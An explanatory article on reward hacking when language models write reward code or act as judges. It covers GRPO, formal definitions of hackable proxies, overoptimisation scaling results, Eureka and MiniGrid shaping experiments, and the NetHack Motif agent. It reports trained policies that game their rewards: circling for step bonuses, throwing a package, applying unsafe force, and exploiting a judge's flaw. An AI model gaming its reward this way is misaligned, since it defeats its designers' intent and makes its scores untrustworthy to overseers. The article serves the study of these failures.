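# Reward hacking when a language model supplies the reward

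## How a language model comes to supply the reward, and what it means to hack it

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, called the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted, and sometimes it gets worse at the intended task. The problem is older than language models, but it has taken a new form because a language model now often supplies the reward, either by writing the program that computes it or by judging the system's outputs.

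### Policy, reward and update

The system being trained is called the policy. In each situation, the policy assigns a probability to each available action and takes one. It then receives a number called the reward. An update makes a small change to the policy's parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. Training repeats this loop many thousands of times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

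Nothing in the loop refers to what the designers had in mind. If the robot's reward measured only visible clutter, hiding the mug under a table would earn as much as washing it up. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing. Their trained agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon and turned in circles, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The optimisation had worked, but the score was a poor measure of racing. Google DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward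 meant to guide the learner towards the goal, which had changed the optimal policy into one of going in circles.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. People do it too. For example, some universities have rejected their best applicants to look more selective. Reward hacking is specification gaming against a training reward. The score used in training is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true quality that the designers care about.

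### Three ways a language model supplies the reward

A program can grade some tasks by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result, or by running code against tests. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checkers depend on problems with accessible answers, and many tasks have none. Human raters can judge those tasks, but they are slow and expensive. Language models have come to supply the reward instead, in three ways.

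One way for a language model to supply the reward is to write reward code, a program that computes the reward from the state of an environment. In Eureka, a 2023 system, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots. This approach is appealing because the language model runs only while writing the program, which then scores every step of training with almost no compute.

Another method is to have the model state preferences. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed Google's PaLM 2 a text with two candidate responses and asked which was better. They took the answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", and asked again with the order reversed, since the order alone can change the choice. A second, smaller network, the reward model, then learned from these labels to give any single response a score. The usual training method pushes the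 preferred response's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. When human evaluators compared summaries from a policy trained with AI labels and one trained with human labels, they preferred each half the time. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences.

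A reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call stale, because it learns from responses the policy wrote before training, and the policy's responses look less and less like those as it changes. To avoid this, they used the third route, in which the language model grades every output during training. They asked it for a score from 1 to 10, weighted each possible score by its probability, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. A language model whose verdicts are used directly as the reward is a training judge. Many training judges return only 0 for wrong or 1 for right, and others work through a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt.

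Developers combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes model-based verifiers for science and mathematics questions, a generative reward model that compares open-ended responses with a fixed reference response, and a rubric judge for research reports. Model-based verifiers can be useful even where a rule-based checker exists. In a test over 450 training steps, the developers found that their verifier outperformed a standard mathematics checker by 2.0% on average.

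### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from one available policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning either of the other rooms.

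| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Training on the proxy favours the first row, and the owner would be better off with the second.

Rewarding more rooms can prevent this reversal if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but not if it can act at random. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and still ignores the kitchen. Without randomness, no two policies come out in opposite orders, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. But a robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both rewards, while one that cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and a true reward of 1. The proxy then ranks the first policy higher even though the second has the higher true reward.

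Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair only if one of them is the same for every policy or both rank all policies identically. A proxy that is only close to the true reward does not qualify. Language models sample their answers, so they are randomised policies, and hardly any judge or reward model could meet this standard.

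The result is weaker than it sounds, as the original paper stresses. The definition counts any reversed pair of policies, including policies that training would never come near, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. It also treats underrating an excellent policy the same as overrating a bad one, although the second is a much bigger worry. A later and looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a proxy that correlates with true reward under some reference policy. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to the practical question of whether training did harm. Experimenters usually also count it as hacking when the reward rises and quality stays flat.

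### How GRPO turns scores into training

Whether training reaches a reversal of this kind depends on how it uses the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. A reward of 0.7 may be good for a hard question but poor for an easy one, so the update needs a baseline. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

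Take a group of eight answers to one mathematics question, of which the training judge accepts the third and the sixth.

1. The scores are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25.
2. The spread of the group, its standard deviation, is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers score 1, a formula that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) spells out. Here it is √12/8, or about 0.43.
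3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the spread. The two accepted answers get +1.73 and the six others −0.58.
4. The update makes every token of the accepted answers more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A cap, typically about 20% either way, limits how far one update can profit from moving a token's probability.

All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a stock opening phrase in an accepted answer is reinforced as much as the reasoning. An accepted answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge had accepted only one of the eight, that answer's advantage would have been +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, which shrinks the contrast to 0.875 for one accepted answer against 0.75 for two. If all eight answers score the same, the group has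 no spread and provides no training signal. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on such training, describes this as GRPO learning from disagreement within a group.

Most versions add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, averaged over text that the policy now writes. An answer that has become three times as probable contributes ln 3, about 1.1. Training multiplies the KL by a coefficient β, which *DeepSeekMath* set at 0.04, and subtracts the result from the objective. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the scorer was reliable. But it doesn't measure quality, so a shift of a given size gets the same penalty whether the model has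 learned algebra or learned to fool the judge.

### An error in a judge, and the exploitation of that error

All judges make mistakes. One measure of this is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that a judge accepts as correct. A judge with a false-positive rate above zero is faulty, but that alone does not mean it has been hacked. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true order of quality among outputs. They say hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts the policy's probability towards outputs that score high but are worse.

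A judge's error leads to reward hacking when the policy can produce at will whatever triggers it. If a judge wrongly accepts answers at random, the accidental rewards are spread across different kinds of wrong answer and mostly slow learning down. But suppose the judge accepts any answer with a certain confident opening, and 1% of the policy's answers begin that way. About one in thirteen groups of eight answers will then contain at least one. On a hard question, where the other seven answers fail, the answer with that opening gets an advantage of +2.65. The opening becomes more common, so more groups contain it and training reinforces it more often. Once all eight answers in a group use it, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer pushes the policy in any direction, including away from the trick. An error that no sampled answer triggers does no damage, because it never affects a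 reward.

This is why a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers before training only weakly predicts how well it will resist exploitation during training. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that the usual accuracy scores for reward models may not match performance in reinforcement learning. Exploitation develops over the course of training, and its onset is the step at which it first becomes measurable.

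### A stand-in for true quality

The training log records the proxy reward, which rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting flaws in the proxy. The log usually omits true quality because, as Wang and colleagues explain, human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and no simple algorithm computes truthfulness or safety. More fundamentally, a designer who could easily compute true quality for every answer would use it as the reward, and there would be no proxy to hack.

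In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got around this by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while scoring the same outputs with the gold model, which had no part in the policy's reward.

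The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score began to fall.

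Their analysis also clarifies the difference between error and exploitation. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for luck. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would raise the gold score by only half a point on average, but would never lower it. The decline must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues expect it to come mainly from outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

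In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the settings they used.

This design is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The paper finds that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much preference data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL before further optimisation stops raising the gold score.

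Other work adapts this setup to check the training judge against a stronger language model, or a panel of them, kept out of training. Papers often call this checker a gold judge too, but "reference judge" is a safer name. Gao and colleagues' gold model produced every label, so the proxy was wrong by definition wherever the two disagreed. Even then, they note, the experiment did not cover the gap between the labels and what people actually want. A reference judge's verdicts are not correct by definition when the training judge learned from other data. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which judge is wrong, and the two may also agree on a mistake.

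## Reward code written by a language model: agents that collect step bonuses and ignore the goal

After a language model writes the reward code, no model monitors the policy's behavior. A flaw in the code persists for the whole training run, and the policy has thousands of episodes in which to encounter it. Detecting the flaw requires a separate measure of whether the policy completed the task, and systems get that measure from different sources.

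### Eureka and Text2Reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this work with a search loop around GPT-4.

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, minus any existing reward code. The source shows which variables a reward could use, such as the position of a robot's fingertips.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward programs. Some crash, but in every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
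3. The system trains a policy under each program that runs.
4. A task metric scores the trained policies, and the program behind the best policy wins.
5. GPT-4 gets the winner back with a written summary of how each component of the reward, and the task metric, changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs.

Each search covers 80 programs over five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task. Across 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot, the resulting rewards beat reward functions written by human experts on 83% of tasks. A few of the generated rewards correlated negatively with the expert's reward but still produced much better policies.

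People wrote the metric in step 4, and for the 20 tasks with two robot hands it tests only success or failure. If a program rewards useless behaviour, the policy trained on it earns a high reward but a poor metric score, and the search drops the program. Eureka therefore filters out any hack that the metric can detect. Its results come from programs selected by a large search, so they are weak evidence of how often a single model-written program is hackable.

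Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric "may not fully align with human intent". In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting gait was a little slower than the one produced by the best metric-selected reward, but most of the 20 outside users who compared videos preferred it.

Later papers treat the human-written metric as Eureka's main limitation. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, point out that a metric is not necessarily easier to write than the reward. Instead of using a metric, they had a vision-language model, which can interpret video, compare the trained racing agents. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, let language models write the metrics too. They found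 that the average candidate reward failed, so their method needs several runs to find a good one.

Text2Reward, a system from the same year as Eureka, has no metric in its loop. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, an expert first describes the environment as a hierarchy of Python classes, and the language model writes reward code from that description and an instruction. In the interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types corrections. This person replaces Eureka's metric, but each candidate takes much more human effort to evaluate.

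### The key-and-door experiments

Seeing how a single program behaves requires removing the selection step. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the task DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. A related task, KeyCorridor, also has three subgoals and requires the agent to navigate a corridor.

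The environment gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and hardly ever does so, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to add shaping rewards, like the targets in CoastRunners. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the shaping code.

The reward code is a Python function that runs after every step and returns the shaped reward. Its inputs are the agent's observation, the action, the environment's own reward and a set of readable facts: the agent's position, what it is carrying, the number of steps so far and a line of text describing the latest event. The function also has a small memory that lasts for one episode, so it can record that it has already rewarded the agent for picking up the key and avoid rewarding it again. Motif, a system for the game NetHack, does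 not need such code because it learns its reward from a language model's preferences.

All groups of agents trained for 3,000 episodes with PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, using ten random seeds. One group had no shaping, and a "one-shot" group used the first valid program Haiku wrote. For the "refined" group, Haiku's program first went through a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeded less than 95% of the time, Haiku received the old code, the results and any automatic warnings, and wrote a new version. Haiku could rewrite the program up to three times before full training. Another group used shaping that people wrote and tuned. The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes, in percent, with standard deviations across seeds.

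| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |
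| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

One-shot code averaged 58.3% on DoorKey-8×8, but most runs must have ended near 0 or near 100, because the standard deviation of 47 points is close to the largest that a percentage can have. When Wang and colleagues trained agents under every combination of five programs and five training seeds, they attributed 96% of the variance to the choice of program, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

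Shaping can also hurt performance. On LavaGap, where the agent must get past lava, one-shot code cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and refinement recovered only part of the loss. On the small DoorKey-5×5 grid, which agents solve without shaping, one-shot code lowered the average to 85.3%. On FourRooms, every kind of shaping did worse than none, and the human-written version did worst.

### Why the agent walks in circles

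One of the programs for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, presumably to encourage exploration. The trained agent walked in circles, accumulated a high reward and completed the task about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, where small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing.

The sums show how badly the program was out of balance. Training discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. An agent that walked forward for ever would collect

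0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

MiniGrid gives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and stops the bonuses. If the agent reaches the goal after n steps, all of them forward, the bonuses on the way are worth 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ) and the goal is worth at most 0.99ⁿ, for a total of at most 2 − 0.99ⁿ. Collecting bonuses indefinitely is worth 2, so the agent would get more by walking past the goal, however close it is.

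Turning earns nothing, so a real circuit is worth less than 2. An agent that takes three steps forward for each turn collects about 1.5, and any circuit with more forward steps than turns earns more than 1. The argument still holds even though episodes stop at a step limit, because the bonuses reach 95% of their final value after 300 steps.

The agent also finds the bonus much sooner than the goal. Even a random agent moves forward several times in its first few dozen actions and collects the bonus each time, whereas the unshaped agents rarely reach the key, door and goal in the right order by chance. By the time an agent might reach the goal by luck, training has already made walking around a habit. The boat in CoastRunners learned to circle a lagoon in much the same way, from targets that people had put there.

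Milder versions are harder to spot. In another DoorKey-8×8 run, Haiku's initial program sensibly gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. By the same calculation, holding the key indefinitely is worth up to 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Over the following revisions, Haiku removed the per-step rewards, raised the door bonus and added a penalty for standing still for 60 steps. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

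### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

There is a way of adding bonuses that rules out this kind of farming. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough measure of progress. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

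where γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. Progress earns a bonus, and undoing it incurs a charge.

If the potential is 0 without the key and 0.5 with it, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Dropping it again gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is discounted to 0.99 × −0.5 = −0.495 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing. If the program had instead given 0.2 for each pickup, the agent could have kept accumulating reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

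The same cancellation works on any path. In the sum of the discounted bonuses from s₀ to sₙ, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same weight, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). On an infinite path, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. The same holds for a path that ends, provided the final state has potential zero. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. This is one of the few constructions that meet the strict condition of Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy can never reverse the order of two policies.

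A bonus for stepping forward cannot take this form. A bonus of this form would give the same total to an agent spinning on the spot and an agent walking in circles if both began at the same starting point. Under Haiku's program, the spinning agent gets no bonus, while the walking agent collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

As Wang and colleagues note, nothing in their setup forces the generated programs to follow the formula. Most of the useful programs used the episode memory to give one-time bonuses. This prevents the agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly, but it can still change which route earns the most reward, so it lacks the formula's guarantee that the best policy stays the best. Even with that guarantee, a badly chosen potential can make the best policy slow to learn.

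### Mistakes that are not hacks

Much of the bad reward code contained more ordinary mistakes. Haiku's code sometimes gave MiniGrid's numbered actions the wrong meaning, for instance by treating 0, which means "turn left", as a compass direction. It also looked up facts that the environment doesn't supply. More rarely, the bonus was too small to affect learning, although Wang and colleagues found this hard to distinguish from training that had gone badly for other reasons.

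These errors lower success, but usually not because the agent exploits them. If a program rewards an event that never occurs, the agent gets no bonus and learns about as slowly as it would without shaping. Its reward and success both stay low, whereas in reward hacking the reward is high despite low success. Some such errors could be exploited, though. If a program mistook turning for moving and rewarded it, the agent would have a reason to spin.

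The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Misreadings of the interface largely stopped once the researchers documented it. When the prompt listed all seven actions and every available fact, none of the accepted programs used an invalid action or an undocumented field. Flooding can occur even in valid code, so an automatic checker for syntax and field names won't detect it.

It is unclear how common flooding is. Wang and colleagues describe it as one of two recurring patterns in a qualitative audit, and the circling agent is a single example.

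### The high-reward, low-success check

After each trial run, an automatic rule warns Haiku that the agent may be hacking the reward if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. An agent that earns 0.02 per step reaches 0.5 after 25 rewarded steps, so the rule easily catches the circling agent. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, a separate rule warns that the shaping may be too weak.

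The check needs a reliable success signal from outside the reward code, which designers rarely have. MiniGrid is an exception because success is trivial to compute. The signal works well for evaluating agents, even though success is too rare for them to learn from.

Still, the rule does not separate farming from real progress. One of Haiku's revised programs gave a reward of 0.5 for each milestone. Under that program, an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to find the goal, earns about 1 without ever succeeding and sets off the warning. The rule can also miss real flooding. The program that rewarded holding the key produced 29% success in its trial. This is above the 20% limit, so by the published thresholds the warning could not have fired, though Haiku removed that reward anyway.

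Wang and colleagues tested the warning's value by switching it off. Over three seeds, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor, but only from 93% to 95% on DoorKey-8×8. They conclude that the check raised false alarms on KeyCorridor and led Haiku to damage good code.

That reading is plausible, but the paper's other results don't support it well. If false alarms were the problem, a stricter trigger should have helped. Instead, success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% to 53% to 48% as the reward cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0. Removing the weak-shaping rule also produced 100% success. Removing a third rule, for stalled learning, cut success to 18%, even though that rule applies only after 1,000 trial episodes and could never fire in trials of 500. Success therefore differed by 53 points between two setups that should have behaved the same, so three seeds are too few to attribute a 29-point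 change to the hacking check.

The check also failed outside the grid worlds, on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where simulated robots earn a continuous reward for moving forward. Neither task defines success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero, alongside average rewards of around 2,000 on HalfCheetah. This triggered the warning after every trial, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with one that checks whether the reward is falling or flat. This stopped the false warnings, but refinement still brought no reliable improvement. On Hopper, agents trained for 1,600 episodes without any shaping reached 882, while the repaired method reached 472 with 1,000 episodes of final training.

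### What the refinement added

The warning was often wrong or missing, so something else must explain much of the rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8. Longer training was not the reason, since one-shot agents trained for 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement can use, reached only 57.9%.

The prompts mattered a great deal. Haiku's refinement prompt contained a fixed list of common failures, including an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, and the one-shot prompt did not. In a control where Haiku saw the trial results but neither the list nor any warnings, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. In a second control, with the results and the list but no warnings, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method's leads of 10 and 16 points over the second control are within the noise. On KeyCorridor, at least, most of the benefit came from telling the model about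 common failures in advance.

In the strictest comparison, both sides received the same full interface description and the same advice. Each refined program started from the program that the one-shot agent used. The researchers repeated the test with two stronger models. Success rates are again percentages over ten paired seeds.

| Model | Task | One-shot, informed | Refined | 95% interval for the difference |
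|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

Making six comparisons raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck, so the researchers applied the Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter. None of the six differences was significant after the correction, but this isn't evidence that refinement does nothing. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. The test calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise if the sign of each change were random. Four changes allow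 only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, before any correction, which is too high for significance however large the improvements were.

Haiku's 46.5% on KeyCorridor is also far below the 86.7% in the main results, which used the same model and number of seeds but a different prompt. A separate rerun over five seeds gave 55.2%. The 86.7% is best treated as one draw from a very wide distribution.

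Plain selection, as in Eureka, is competitive with refinement. Writing three programs and keeping the one with the best trial reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8. A small population search with the same budget as refinement chose programs by success and return and gave no warnings. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6% for refinement, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%, though neither difference is statistically clear. A search that keeps whatever solves the task can get rid of a hack without diagnosing it.

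### Exploits that pass the task metric

Selection offers no protection when the hacked behaviour also satisfies the metric. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was instructed to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. Under a reward that Eureka had generated, the robot threw the package. It still passed the success test because the package reached the target. Eureka's summary of training contains only numbers, which can look similar whether the package is thrown or pushed.

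Their own system shows videos of each trained policy to a vision-language model, which scores how well the policy follows each part of the instruction and suggests changes to the code. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, it followed instructions better than Eureka at a similar success rate. GPT-5 guided the search, and GPT-4.1 gave the ratings for that comparison. Both steps favour behaviour that looks right on video to an OpenAI model, so the ratings are less independent evidence than human ratings would be.

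*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements 14 such methods, used only two human raters, both of them among its authors. Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward code. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 filmed policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The nine policies flailed, and the raters judged all of them unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a quirk of training, the researchers scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward.

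The flaw here is in the reward that people wrote for the benchmark. Most of the methods tested use that reward to pick the winning program, so the search optimises it, and a model-written program can win by training policies that exploit it. Such exploits could have serious consequences on a real robot. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object.

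Other results from the same benchmark suggest that policies did not commonly collect step bonuses and ignore the goal in its tasks. Only four design choices clearly helped, and one was keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own model-written reward instead of the final version. If policies had routinely been exploiting those rewards, choosing the highest scorer should have made results worse. However, the nine tasks in that comparison were mostly simple arm movements and did not include the humanoid.

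Replacing the human metric with a model's judgement brings a different weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that human ratings of task completion differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, for good and bad policies alike. Claude Opus 5, judging from video frames, did about as well on poor policies, but its error grew to about 0.42 on the best ones, which are the policies a search has to choose among. Success tests written as code can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed episodes in one robot-programming system. In about a quarter of them, the test contradicted the instruction or required something that was not in it.

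## Preferences over game events: the NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

A fault in a success test can go unnoticed until an agent is capable enough to reach it. This happened in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon each time. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the game with a reward built from a language model's preferences. The agents played unusually well, but on the hardest task they learned to earn the reward by eating a hallucinogen.

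### From game messages to a reward

NetHack prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on 10 to 20% of its screens. Motif gets its reward from these messages in three phases.

In the first phase, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, compares pairs of messages. The researchers drew 500,000 pairs from messages collected from agents at various stages of training on the game score. They prompted Llama to recall facts about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one that showed more progress, or neither. The prompt also listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as signs of good play. Llama's reasoning was sometimes unsound. In one comparison, it chose a message about a staircase over one about solid stone because stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon, although this staircase led up.

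In the second phase, a small reward model learns to give each message m a score r(m) that reproduces these choices. The probability that message 1 beats message 2 is

P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = e^r(m₁) / (e^r(m₁) + e^r(m₂)).

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to Llama's choice. If Llama chose message 1 and message 1's score is one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If message 1's score is one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores harder towards the order Llama preferred. When Llama chose neither, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which pulls the scores together.

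The third phase is reinforcement learning. The researchers first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then defined the message reward as

r_message(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold ε is the median score, so messages in the lower half give no reward. This removes some of the noise from Llama's mistakes, but it also removes penalties. The agent received no penalty for triggering messages about hurting a pet, even though they had some of the lowest scores.

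N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. The reward falls to an eighth of its first value on the second appearance and a twenty-seventh on the third, so the total for a message is at most about 1.2 times the first reward, however often the message recurs. The circling agent in DoorKey could keep collecting its bonus because the 0.02 per step never shrank. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, their agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their action set did not let them use.

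The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own:

r_total = α₁ r_message + α₂ r_game.

For tasks with a single reward at the end, the weights were 0.1 for the preference-based reward and 10 for the task reward. Success gave 50 points before weighting, so it counted as much as 5,000 new messages that each scored one standard deviation above average.

The agent can influence which events happen, but the game writes the messages. This makes it harder for the agent to exploit quirks of the reward model, such as a preference the researchers noticed for longer messages. A chatbot can exploit such quirks more easily because it writes the text that its reward model scores.

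### What the message reward achieved

An agent trained only on the message reward achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. An agent trained on both rewards did better still. The message reward depended partly on the score, since the messages came from agents trained on the score and the prompt mentioned it. But agents also performed well when the researchers removed every hint about good play from the prompt.

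The agents also played differently. The score-trained agent rushed deeper into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the message-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on the message reward alone did so 33.4% of the time, although their rate varied widely between runs.

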